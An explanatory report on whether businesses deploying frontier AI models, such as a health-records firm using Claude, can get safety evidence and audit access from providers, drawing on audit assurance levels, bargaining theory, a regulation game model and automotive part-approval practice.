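# Can companies that deploy frontier AI obtain safety information and audit access from its providers?

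## Who supplies frontier AI, who deploys it, and what deployers could ask for

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. The few companies that develop these models and supply them to others, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called providers. The many thousands of businesses and public bodies that use the models in their own products or operations are called deployers. Deployers answer to their own customers for what the model does, but they see little of how the provider tested or secured it. It is unsettled whether they can use their position as paying customers to learn more.

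Elation Health, an American company that sells electronic health records software to primary care practices, is a deployer. The software's Clinical Insights feature condenses a patient's chart into a short summary before a visit. Since November 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, has generated these summaries. According to an Anthropic marketing page, *Elation Health delivers faster clinical insights with Claude*, the software has more than 46,000 clinical users, who care for 24 million patients.

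Before buying Claude, Elation ran it on real primary care tasks and measured speed and accuracy. On safety, it relied on Anthropic's reputation. Kyna Fong, the chief executive, gave the strength of the model and Anthropic's "reputation for responsible AI" as her reasons, both on Anthropic's page and in Fierce Healthcare's *Elation Health embeds Anthropic's Claude into EHR to power chart summaries*. Neither account mentions Elation asking for or receiving safety documentation (written evidence about a model's tested risks, limits, safeguards, changes and incidents).

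Elation can see the model's inputs and outputs, but not its training, the filters Anthropic runs around it, or any test results Anthropic has not shared. Public documents provide only some of this missing information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or let readers tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

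The gap matters in medicine. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review of "ambient scribes" (tools that draft clinical notes from a recorded consultation), cites one study that found at least one error in 70% of draft notes. In another, an average of 26.3% of key clinical elements were missing or wrong across platforms. These rates may not apply to chart summaries, which are a different task. Elation's summaries link each statement to its source in the chart so that a clinician can check it. This helps more with invented facts than with missing ones, because there is no link for an allergy the model left out.

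### The chain from provider to patient

Anthropic makes the model that Elation builds into its software, and clinicians use that software, which affects their patients. Many supply chains are longer because one company develops the model and another hosts it, running it on servers and handling customers' requests. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Mistral Large, a French company's model that Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud. OpenAI both developed and hosted the model for Duolingo Max, a language-learning product built on GPT-4. For ChatGPT, OpenAI develops and hosts the model and also sells the finished application.

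Intermediaries stand between provider and deployer. Some are cloud platforms that resell access, and others are software vendors that embed the model in products they sell. Elation is itself an intermediary for medical practices that use its software. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the industry as a network, in which one organisation is "upstream" of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The same cloud company may rent servers to a provider, resell that provider's model, train a rival model and sell its own applications. The map draws on over 13,000 public documents, covers about 9,700 organisations and shows that control of scarce inputs is concentrated near the top of the supply chain. It omits private deals, where a provider's promises to a particular customer would appear.

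Each extra company in the supply chain makes it less clear whom the deployer should ask. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, but in *Model deprecations* it tells customers on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them. Heroku, a cloud platform that offers Anthropic's models among others, sets its own dates. It ended access to Claude 3 Haiku on 3 September 2026 and to Claude 4 Sonnet on 7 October.

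Companies further down the supply chain also get less information. Carta Healthcare processes clinical data for hospitals with Claude, through Amazon's Bedrock service. In Anthropic's *Carta Healthcare cuts clinical data processing time by 66% with Claude*, a Carta executive says Anthropic's published research on bias and alignment helped the firm get through hospitals' vetting. Carta can share published research with hospitals, but it might not be allowed to pass on a confidential test report. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, a 2026 paper written from a health system's perspective, describes commercial AI scribes as opaque systems that often process clinical data on the vendor's infrastructure and limit the institution's control over it.

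Providers also lack some information that deployers have. Stein and colleagues point out that the application developer holds the data on how people use the product and expects the model's host to respect its privacy. The provider therefore knows the model while the deployer knows the setting, such as a hospital ward, and a failure caused by the combination may not be obvious to either of them.

### What a deployer would want to know

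A deployer has no use for everything a provider knows. It needs the items that would change a decision. For a firm like Elation these would be:

- Evaluation results with the test conditions: which version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to make it fail. These bear on whether to use the model for patient charts at all, and on which tests the firm should repeat with its own data.
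- Known failures. If the provider knows that the model drops items from very long documents, the deployer can limit the length of the chart or have clinicians check the medication list separately.
- Changes to safeguards. A provider can alter the filters around a model while the model stays the same. A stricter filter might begin to refuse notes about an overdose. The deployer needs to hear of the change so that it can decide whether to rerun its tests.
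- Notice of model updates and retirements, which sets the calendar for testing and migration. After the retirement date, requests to an Anthropic model simply fail. Elation needed three days of engineering and about two weeks of rollout to switch to Claude, so 60 days would suit it well enough. A hospital with a formal validation process might find that tight.
- Incident reports, which inform the decision to switch a feature off, warn users, or search old summaries for the same fault.
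- Security evidence, which bears on whether to send patient data to the model in the first place. At Carta, security decided the choice of model.

Timing matters for most of the items on this list. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks, because providers keep adjusting filters, routing and tools. A short, recent notice may therefore be more useful to a deployer than a thorough report that is several months old.

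### Steps of access

The first step is to read public documents, which takes the deployer only time. The main one is the system card, the report that a provider publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. System cards differ a good deal in how they describe outside testing, and they often leave out the methods. The second step is to ask for confidential documents, such as a fuller test report that the provider releases under a non-disclosure agreement. The third is to ask for an assurance report, such as the familiar SOC 2 report on security controls, in which an independent assessor sets out findings that a customer accepts in place of its own inspection.

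Besides reading documents, a deployer can question the provider's staff. It can also test the model with special access, for instance with the safety filters switched off, or have an expert do so. Finally, it can inspect records and systems, such as training logs, incident files, and the record of who approved a release and why. Audit access means a right to question staff or examine systems or records in these ways, in person or through an appointed auditor, so a helpful answer from an account manager doesn't count.

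Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that even most professional evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House document pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). California's governor signed two laws that month, one on standards for verification organisations and one creating a registry of evaluators. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would embed outside evaluators in the laboratories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

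These schemes give access to the evaluator, so a deployer benefits only if it receives the findings. The evaluator also signs a contract with the company it assesses. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the legislator behind both California laws called this a possible conflict of interest. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that funding, depth of access and reporting lines were all still undecided in October. Even conversations between evaluators and a provider's staff can be contentious. OpenAI dismissed three employees over their handling of sensitive information, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

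### What an audit can establish

An "audit" can mean three weeks of testing over the internet or years of on-site inspection. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to distinguish between such audits. At higher levels, the auditor has to take less on trust. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What can still escape | Cost |
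|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Remote testing of several model versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | The system examined has no glaring problem | Gaps between paper and practice; undisclosed systems; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial view of the model's internals; incident records; staff interviews | The company's own tests hold up on repetition, and it followed its release rules in the cases sampled | Trouble outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
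| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to the models and authority to examine anything | The company has no major undisclosed training run, and has not misrepresented anything material | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Verification of hardware, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company's claims hold even if it tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

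An AAL-1 auditor might report, after three weeks, that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That finding is useful, but it relies heavily on the company's own statements. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and also confirms that the model under test is the one customers get, which a deployer has no good way to check alone. When it was written, the paper classed a handful of existing assessments as AAL-1 and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026. It described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as out of reach. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

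A deployer could still misread a good audit. The auditor may have examined the flagship model while the deployer runs a smaller one, as Elation does, or the provider may have changed the filters since. No audit level establishes whether the model summarises charts well, which is what a clinic cares about most. The audits are deliberately placed upstream, at the provider, and particular uses are expected to have separate assessments. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR that it is hard to make test results informative about settings beyond those tested.

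A medium-sized software firm is unlikely to spend $600,000 to audit one supplier. If a thousand deployers split the cost, each would pay $600.

### Why providers hold back

Providers have real reasons for secrecy. Training methods and data are trade secrets. Security documents and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be valuable to a thief, and each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Detailed accounts of how safeguards fail could help people who want to defeat them, so companies already withhold some of their analysis of chemical and biological threats. Privacy rules restrict access to some datasets, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain material. A written list of known failures could be used against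 a provider in a lawsuit, though a record of independent audits might equally help it show that it took reasonable care. Inspections also take staff time, which grows quickly if every customer wants its own.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The risk of misuse justifies withholding details of how to break a filter from almost everyone, but it doesn't justify withholding from Elation the fact that the filter changed. Cost is a strong objection to a thousand separate inspections, but a weak one to sending the same report to a thousand customers. Trade secrets and security needn't prevent access, since companies routinely open sensitive files to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. Technical tools for doing the same with AI models are at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out one secure environment, but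 only on small systems outside production. On the whole, the reasons for secrecy support giving the most sensitive material to a trusted auditor instead of to customers, but they are poor reasons for not telling customers about updates and incidents.

### The claim about business customers

Miles Brundage, lead author on the assurance levels, worked at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports Brundage's view that pressure to accept audits might come from big businesses that buy AI models, insurers, investors or governments. In his view, the businesses may demand audits to have some assurance that the models work as promised and carry no hidden risks.

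The reasoning behind the suggestion is familiar from other markets. If buyers cannot tell a careful provider from a careless one, the careful provider bears the cost of its care without reward. A credible audit lets buyers identify careful providers and reward them. But Brundage and his co-authors are more guarded in their paper than the suggestion sounds in *Fortune*. They point out that some developers sell little to businesses and that others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. They are uncertain how far demand from enterprise customers, insurers and investors will go, and they want governments to make audits a condition of their own purchases.

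The claim holds only if deployers want the evidence enough to delay or refuse a purchase, and providers care about losing them as customers. According to published accounts, Elation based its purchase on its own performance tests and Anthropic's good reputation. Elation is one medium-sized customer, described largely in the seller's marketing, and Brundage was talking about big businesses. Still, for the claim to hold, purchases like Elation's would have to depend on that evidence too.

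## What theory says about a buyer's power over a dominant supplier

A provider needs a reason to share safety evidence, even with a deployer willing to hold up a purchase over it. Since the 1950s, economists and sociologists have debated when a customer can make a stronger supplier do something it would rather not do, mostly with steel, groceries and wages in mind. Their theories can't settle what happens in the AI market, but they show which quantities to look for, above all what each side would lose if the deal fell through.

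### Strong sellers and strong buyers

In standard economics, rivals limit what a seller can charge, because a mill that overcharges loses its customers to another mill. In a 1952 chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that this was no longer the typical restraint in American industry. A few large firms dominated many markets, newcomers found those markets hard to enter, and the incumbents avoided competing on price. Galbraith argued that the restraint now came from large customers or suppliers, and he called it countervailing power.

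His boldest claim was that this power tends to arise by itself. When a seller earns monopoly profits, its customers have a motive to organise, because organised customers can take a share of those profits. His clearest case was labour, where the weak party sells and the strong party buys. In the early 1920s American steelworkers worked a seventy-two-hour week. A customer who disliked a steel mill's prices could go elsewhere or do without steel, but a worker usually couldn't move and needed the job. He thought the steelworkers' union arose because of the steel companies' power. Most American farmers had no such power over their workers and no monopoly profits to share, and farm workers had no significant union. In California, where large farms did have power over their workers, there were persistent attempts to organise one.

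This theory implies that profitable AI providers should eventually face organised deployers. But in Galbraith's examples the reward is money, and a deployer with some leverage has to decide how far to use it to get a safety report rather than a lower price. Galbraith also conceded that countervailing power sometimes fails to appear or is prevented, though he complained that critics made too much of these exceptions.

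George Stigler, another economist, raised a more damaging objection in 1954. Even if a strong buyer emerges, he argued, it has no clear reason to pass its gains on to anyone. Two powerful firms can split the monopoly profit and leave the public paying what it paid before.

Dobson and Waterson (1997), in *Countervailing Power and Consumer Prices*, model the objection formally, with several retailers negotiating with a single supplier. When the number of retailers falls, the rest bargain harder, but shop prices fall only if shoppers regard the retailers as very close substitutes. Even then, consumers may not benefit, because the supplier may protect its profits by refusing to supply some retailers and dealing exclusively with others. This matters in practice because, as Gaudin notes, competition authorities' merger guidelines treat buyer power as a possible source of benefits to consumers,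 which assumes that buyers pass on their savings.

Stigler's objection applies only partly to safety information. A large hospital group might obtain a confidential test report, keep it to itself as it would a discount, and use it to negotiate a better liability clause. Patients would be no safer, and smaller deployers would learn nothing. But if the hospital group's questions lead the provider to fix a fault in the model, the fix reaches everyone who uses that version.

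### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, offered a more general account. He thought it a mistake to treat power as something that a person or an organisation has. Power belongs to a relationship, so it means little to call a provider powerful without adding over whom. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and he set it equal to B's dependence on A:

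power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Party B depends more on party A the more B values what A controls, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere, allowing for the expense and effort involved. A's dependence on B is determined the same way. The difference between the two is the power advantage of the less dependent party.

Elation depends on Anthropic for its chart summaries, though it could switch to another model after some engineering and retesting. Anthropic depends on Elation for fees, which other customers could replace. Emerson gives the example of many home builders who are connected to a single lender but not to each other. Thousands of deployers that each deal separately with one provider form the same pattern.

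An imbalance like this can shrink in exactly four ways, because there are two parties and two ingredients of dependence for each.

| Change | What happens in general | What a deployer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The weaker party comes to care less about what the stronger one controls | Keep AI out of functions that it can't check or can't afford to lose |
| New sources | The weaker party finds the same thing elsewhere | Use several providers' models; run its own safety tests |
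| Status | The stronger party comes to care more about the weaker one | Offer a public endorsement or a long contract |
| Coalition | The weaker parties act as one, so the stronger can't turn from one to another | Demand a single audit together, and refuse together |

Diversification belongs in the second row. In-house expertise is harder to place because a deployer wants both a model and information about the model from its provider. A team that can check chart summaries for missing allergies gives the deployer another source of information, but it doesn't reduce the deployer's dependence on the provider's model unless the team can also run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) in its place.

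The third row describes something deployers already do. Emerson observed that people often reward others with prestige because it is easy to give and the recipient values it highly. A deployer could ask for a test report in return for an endorsement like the one Elation gave Anthropic.

In this theory, deployers form a coalition only when they deal with the provider as a single party. Deployers that share test results in a forum gain new sources of information, which is useful, but each still deals with the provider alone. A coalition works best when all its members can benefit from the same reward. An audit report fits that condition well because one member can read it without leaving less for the others, while priority access to scarce computing power does not fit it at all.

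The weaker party can also come to mind giving in less. Emerson calls this cost reduction and separates it from the four changes because it leaves the imbalance as it was. A deployer does something similar if it persuades itself that a provider's reputation is enough evidence, because it then feels better about the purchase without gaining any power.

Emerson's theory predicts which way power shifts but not by how much, so it can't predict by itself who will give way in a contract. He deliberately left it to later research to measure how much a party's dependence reflects how strongly it cares about what the other side controls and how available that is elsewhere. His evidence came mainly from small groups, a very different setting from a software contract. In two experiments, people conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less if other groups accepted them.

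### A threat that is credible and still fails

Every figure in this example is invented. A deployer brings its provider $6m a year after the cost of serving it. The deployer demands a yearly audit, which would cost the provider $8m a year in staff time, security precautions, and the risk that secrets leak or findings turn up in a lawsuit. A rival with an equally good model allows the audit. The audit is worth $3m a year to the deployer, and switching to the rival would cost the deployer $2m.

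Some of that $2m would pay for rewriting and retesting. Deployers that have fine-tuned a model (trained it further on their own data) would pay more to leave. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how the provider keeps the fine-tuned model on its own infrastructure and charges for its use. A deployer that leaves would have to tune another one.

If the deployer leaves, it gets an audit worth $3m for $2m, a gain of $1m in the first year alone, so its threat to leave is credible. The provider should still refuse the deployer's demand, because losing the deployer would cost it $6m, less than the $8m it would spend by agreeing.

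Now suppose five such customers make the demand together and agree to share one audit. The audit still costs the provider $8m, but refusing now puts $30m of margin at risk, so it gives in. Two customers would have been enough, because their combined margin of $12m also exceeds the cost.

The result changes again if computing capacity is scarce, because a provider with a queue of buyers can resell most of the capacity that departing customers free up. If it resells 90% of the five customers' capacity, it loses only $3m when they leave, so it refuses again.

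| Customers threatening to leave | Margin at stake | Share the provider can resell | What the provider would lose | Cost of the audit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6m | None | $6m | $8m | Refuses |
| 5 | $30m | None | $30m | $8m | Agrees |
| 5 | $30m | 90% | $3m | $8m | Refuses |
| 14 | $84m | 90% | $8.4m | $8m | Agrees |

For the group of five, the turning point comes when the provider can resell about 73% of the capacity. Above that, they lose.

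Scarcity also hurts customers because they can switch only to a rival with enough spare capacity to serve them. A large deployer is worth more to its provider, but it has to move all its traffic at once, and a rival that could quickly take on a small firm may not have the capacity for a large one. The number of rivals also matters. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, raise the concern that AI could strengthen a few large corporate ecosystems, which would leave deployers with fewer alternatives.

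The provider could also offer a discount, which would be cheaper than an audit. The lone customer gains $1m by leaving, so a price cut of slightly more than $1m would keep it, and the provider would still earn nearly $5m. Discounts of a little over $1m each would keep the whole group and cost about $5m in total, compared with $8m for the audit. This is close to what Stigler had in mind. The customers have real power and use it, and the result is a private transfer of money between firms.

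The five customers can do better by offering to pay for part of the audit. If each contributes $1m, the provider keeps $27m, compared with about $25m after the discounts. Each customer pays $1m for an audit worth $3m to it, a gain of $2m, compared with about $1m from the discount. A lone customer cannot strike such a bargain, because the audit costs the provider far more than one customer would pay.

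The example treats the audit as a yearly expense. If one audit stayed useful for three years, a single customer's margin over that time would be $18m, and that customer could win the audit by itself. But models and filters change so quickly that an audit is unlikely to stay useful that long.

### Why customers may leave the effort to others

Five customers acting together have more bargaining power than one, but each would prefer to leave the work to the other four. This free-rider problem arises because an audit that one customer wins can benefit every customer of the same model.

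In the case without resale, two customers are enough to get the provider to agree to an audit. If taking part costs each customer $1m in legal fees, staff time and contributions, and everyone gets to see the report, an audit leaves each customer that took part $2m ahead and each one that stayed out $3m ahead. The first customer to join risks losing $1m if nobody follows. Once one has joined, a second has a reason to, because there will be no audit without it. A third has no reason to join. So there are two stable outcomes. Either two customers pay for an audit that benefits all five, or nobody takes part.

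d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues studied a similar problem among sellers in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, which analyses cartels that raise a market's price while other firms remain outside. The outsiders get a disproportionate share of the benefit, but some cartel is always stable when the number of firms is finite and their costs are the same. This is only an analogy for buyers seeking an audit, but it suggests that free-riding needn't destroy a coalition altogether, and that a small group may carry on even when it can see others profiting from its work.

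A large coalition is more fragile. With 90% resale, the customers need fourteen members, and the coalition fails if one drops out. Each member therefore has a strong reason to stay if it trusts the other thirteen, but it may doubt any one of them.

Customers can reduce free-riding by sharing the audit report only with those who helped pay for it. Banks have audited cloud providers jointly, so shared audits are at least feasible. But if the auditor finds a fault and the provider fixes it, customers who paid nothing also get the better model. Restricting the report also works against the public interest in safety, since a clinic outside the group might need the same warning.

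Deployers may also compete with each other, in which case they may not want the same thing. Qian and colleagues model one provider that sells to two competing downstream firms. In this model, policies that strengthen competition on quality, such as action against misleading claims about AI products, always help consumers. They also raise the provider's profits and lower the downstream firms' profits. Policies that strengthen price competition can raise the downstream firms' profits and lower the provider's. The model covers fees but not audits, and neither firm can threaten to leave because there is only one provider. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that deployers will campaign for evidence that makes their products easier to compare. For example, a software vendor might want to know its model's failure rate but not want its customers to know it.

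To exploit this rivalry, a provider might give its largest customer a private briefing on condition that the customer tells nobody. The coalition would then lose the member whose departure weakens it most. The supplier in Dobson and Waterson's model protects itself in a similar way, through exclusive deals.

### Why providers might disclose without pressure

According to a well-known argument called unravelling, none of this pressure should be necessary. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

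Suppose five providers have models with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each provider knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Buyers can't see the scores but will pay more for a safer model. If all five keep quiet, buyers assume that each model has the average score, 3. The provider with a 5 could charge more if buyers knew its score, so it publishes. Buyers now know that the remaining four average 2.5, so the provider with a 4 publishes too. The average of the rest falls to 2, and the provider with a 3 publishes. The average then falls to 1.5, and the provider with a 2 publishes. Buyers can then infer that the last provider has a 1, even though it has published nothing.

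The chain of disclosures relies on several assumptions, and most of them look doubtful in the AI market. If they held, a deployer would only need to read what providers publish and treat every gap as bad news. Providers do publish system cards, so something like this may be happening.

Providers will all disclose only if publishing has little or no downside for them. Suppose the risks of publishing are equivalent to losing 1.2 points. The providers with a 5 and a 4 still publish, but the one with a 3 stays silent because publishing would gain it only one point over the average of the silent group. Three of the five then remain silent, and buyers can't tell a mediocre provider from a bad one. This reasoning suggests that providers will volunteer information that carries little risk and withhold detailed accounts of how their safeguards fail.

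Buyers must also know that the provider has the information. A provider that never tested its model on long medical records has nothing to report about them, and buyers can't tell its silence from concealment. This gives providers a reason to skip some tests.

The claims also have to be checkable. Most scores are published without the exact test conditions, which makes them weak evidence if a provider can get a flattering score by testing gently. Qian and colleagues note that consumers can't easily foresee how often a product built on an AI model will invent things, and that some firms have exaggerated what their products can do. Their example is DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" that fell short of its promises. They argue that competition between the firms softens when quality is this hard to judge, and the pressure to disclose depends on that competition.

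The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a good score. A clinic worries that a model will omit allergies, while a bank worries that it will leak account data, and the same model could do well on one and badly on the other. Without a single ranking, there is no obvious "best" provider to start the chain.

Finally, buyers have to notice when a seller stays silent and hold it against the seller. This is probably the assumption that fails most often in practice. No published account describes Elation asking for safety documents, and a buyer that never asks can't draw conclusions from a refusal. Even a suspicious buyer still needs an outside option.

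Deployers could repair some of these conditions themselves. If several hundred of them sent every provider the same short questionnaire, a blank answer would be visible and harder to pass off as an oversight. An independent auditor could check the answers. Disclosure would still be burdensome, so even some providers with little to hide would stay silent.

### When the deployer has to do the safety work

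Deployers can also respond to missing evidence by doing more of the safety work themselves, and regulators can require them to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game between a provider and a deployer that adapts the provider's model for a particular use to study how the provider would react to such a requirement. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published the paper.

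A regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the provider, the deployer, both or neither. The two firms then bargain over how to split the revenue from the finished product. Next, the provider builds its model to safety level s₀. The deployer moves last and either keeps that level or raises it to s₁. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and the product earns an amount r for each unit of it. Costs rise with the square of a firm's effort, so each further improvement is dearer than the one before. If δ is the provider's share of the revenue, the payoffs are:

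provider: δ·r·s₁ − c₀·s₀²

deployer: (1 − δ)·r·s₁ − c₁·(s₁ − s₀)²

Here c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for the provider and the deployer, respectively. The solution starts with the deployer, which moves last. It takes s₀ as given and adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens when it has added (1 − δ)r/2c₁. The provider anticipates this and, by the same reasoning, supplies δr/2c₀. If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

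If the regulator now requires only the deployer to ensure a level of 0.49, the provider no longer has to contribute anything, even though the two firms already do better than 0.49 without the rule. The deployer must bring the product up to that level or give up the business. Since it can still make a small profit, it does all the work, and the provider takes half the revenue at no cost.

| Rule | Provider's contribution | Deployer's contribution | Safety of the product | Provider's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
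|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second row, safety falls by only 0.01, but the deployer loses nearly all of its profit. Other floors reduce safety more. With the same figures, a floor just above 0.375 lowers the product's safety to that level, a quarter below what it would be with no rule. A floor under 0.375 has no effect, because the provider then earns more by continuing as before.

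Laufer and colleagues prove that in the one-number version with costs of this form, whenever both firms get some of the revenue, some floor below the unregulated level makes the product less safe. They also solved 49,686 games in which the firms choose performance as well as safety, and again found that weak rules aimed mostly at the deployer could reduce safety. The range of harmful floors is wider when the provider takes a larger share of the revenue, so deployers with little bargaining power have the most to fear from a weak rule that applies only to them.

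The third row of the table shows why duties on both firms can help. Both would earn more if each contributed 0.5, but neither can rely on the other to do so. Once the provider has contributed 0.5, the deployer does best by adding only 0.25. The provider foresees this and contributes less. Requiring minimum contributions from both firms prevents these cutbacks. The product becomes twice as safe and each firm is better off, so both would have reason to support the rule. The minimums have to be affordable, since a firm that would lose money by complying will withdraw.

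In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer writes that the model doesn't measure any existing law and that policymakers can't use it to choose between audits, liability and taxes. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* reports that providers might respond to deployer-only rules by cutting back on third-party safety audits. That is a plausible reading, but the model doesn't include audits. It has a single quantity called safety, and the provider supplies more or less of it.

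For deployers, the biggest gap in the theoretical model is its assumption that they see exactly how safe the provider's AI model is before deciding how much safety to add. Real deployers lack this information. Laufer himself points out that a company building software for clinical notes can't easily identify weaknesses it inherits from the underlying AI model. A deployer that overestimates s₀ will add too little safety without knowing it. The theoretical model also assumes that a deployer with enough money can make up any shortfall, but deployers may be unable to fix some faults that arise in training.

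### What in-house expertise changes

In the model, a deployer's own safety expertise does much less harm than the weak rule, though it can also lead the provider to do less. Suppose expertise halves the deployer's cost of adding safety, so that c₁ falls from 1 to 0.5. If revenue is still split equally, the deployer adds 0.5 instead of 0.25. The provider still contributes 0.25, because c₁ doesn't appear in its formula, and the product's safety reaches 0.75. If the firms then renegotiate the split to maximise their joint earnings, the provider's share falls to a third and its contribution to about 0.17. Some of the work moves to the deployer, but the product's safety rises to about 0.83.

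A software vendor takes a bigger risk by guaranteeing its hospitals a fixed level of safety than by being skilled at making its product safe. If it guarantees that level whatever state the underlying model is in, the provider can rely on the guarantee just as it would rely on a legal minimum. The vendor would do better to obtain a matching commitment from the provider before it promises anything. That commitment is worth little unless someone can check that the provider keeps it, which gives the vendor a reason to want audit access.

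Expertise can strengthen or weaken a deployer's bargaining position. In the invented example, a deployer with a good set of tests can vet a rival's model quickly, so its switching cost might fall from $2m to $1m. That strengthens its threat to leave. But a deployer that can find many faults itself gains less from an audit. If the audit's value to it also drops from $3m to $1.5m, leaving yields only $0.5m in the first year, and the threat is weaker than it was before either change. Neither change affects the provider's calculation, in which the $6m of lost margin is still less than the $8m cost of an audit.

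A skilled team can ask for less. Suppose it works out that what it really needs is a dated record of changes to the provider's filters, which is worth $1.5m to the deployer and costs the provider $200,000 to supply. If switching providers costs $1m, the deployer would leave to get the record. Even a provider that can resell 90% of the freed capacity would then lose $600,000, three times the cost of supplying the record. In the same tight market, five customers who demand a full audit would get nothing.

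## How industrial buyers obtain safety evidence from their suppliers

Before they place an order, while the supplier still wants the business, car makers settle what evidence it must provide. Suppliers provide this evidence through a standard procedure, the production part approval process (PPAP), for which the Automotive Industry Action Group, a trade body, publishes the manual. The process is mandatory under IATF 16949, the car industry's quality management standard, according to *PPAP*, a guide by the consultancy Kaizen Institute. The two sides usually negotiate the particular requirements during quoting, according to Quality-One, another consultancy.

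### One part through approval

A car maker might order steel pins for a brake pedal with a diameter of 10.00 mm, plus or minus 0.05 mm (the figures are invented). The supplier builds its tooling and makes a first run of pins on the equipment it will use for the real order. It then has to show that it has understood the car maker's drawing and that its process can keep producing pins that match it. Texas Instruments' *Production Part Approval Process* gives these as the purpose of production part approval.

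A full file has up to 18 elements. For the pin, the most informative ones would be these:

| Record | What the car maker learns |
|---|---|
| Design record | Every dimension and material property the pin must have |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | How each production step could go wrong, how serious the result would be, and what the supplier does about it |
| Control plan | What the supplier measures during production, how often, and how it reacts to a bad reading |
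| Measurement system analysis | Whether the supplier's gauges, and the people using them, give consistent readings |
| Process study | How much the pins vary |
| Part submission warrant | A signed summary of the file, with the part's revision and pass or fail results |

The process study boils down to a number called Cpk:

Cpk = distance from the average to the nearest tolerance limit ÷ (3 × standard deviation)

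If the pins average exactly 10.00 mm with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm, Cpk is 0.05 ÷ 0.03, or 1.67. iFactory's *PPAP Explained* gives that as the minimum for new tooling. If the variation follows a bell curve, fewer than one pin in a million would fall outside the limits. If the tool wears and the average drifts to 10.02 mm, Cpk drops to 1 and about 1,350 pins in a million are too thick. The car maker can follow all this without learning how the supplier sets up its lathes, so the supplier discloses very little by sharing Cpk, the most useful number in the file.

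How much of the file the car maker receives depends on which of five submission levels applies. DISCUS Software, which sells tools for preparing these files, describes the levels. At level 1 the supplier sends only the warrant. At level 2 it sends the warrant with samples and limited data, and at level 3, the usual choice, with samples and the complete data. At level 4 the car maker picks the records it wants. At level 5 it also reviews the complete data at the supplier's site.

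According to iFactory, the supplier must complete every element and keep it on file, even when the submission level is low. Quality-One adds that the customer may ask for a submission at any time in the part's life, so a car maker that once accepted a one-page warrant can later ask for the rest. The wait is also tolerable. Gore's *PPAP (Production Part Approval Process) Overview*, written by a supplier for its customers, quotes one week for level 1 and three to five weeks for levels 2 to 4.

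Approval lapses when the part or the process changes. The pin maker has to submit again if it replaces its tooling or buys steel from another source. According to 16949 Store, a training vendor, it also has to resubmit when it corrects a fault in an earlier submission. The pin maker must apply the same procedure to its own suppliers. If the steel mill alters its process, it should tell the pin maker, which should then tell the car maker before the new steel goes into a car.

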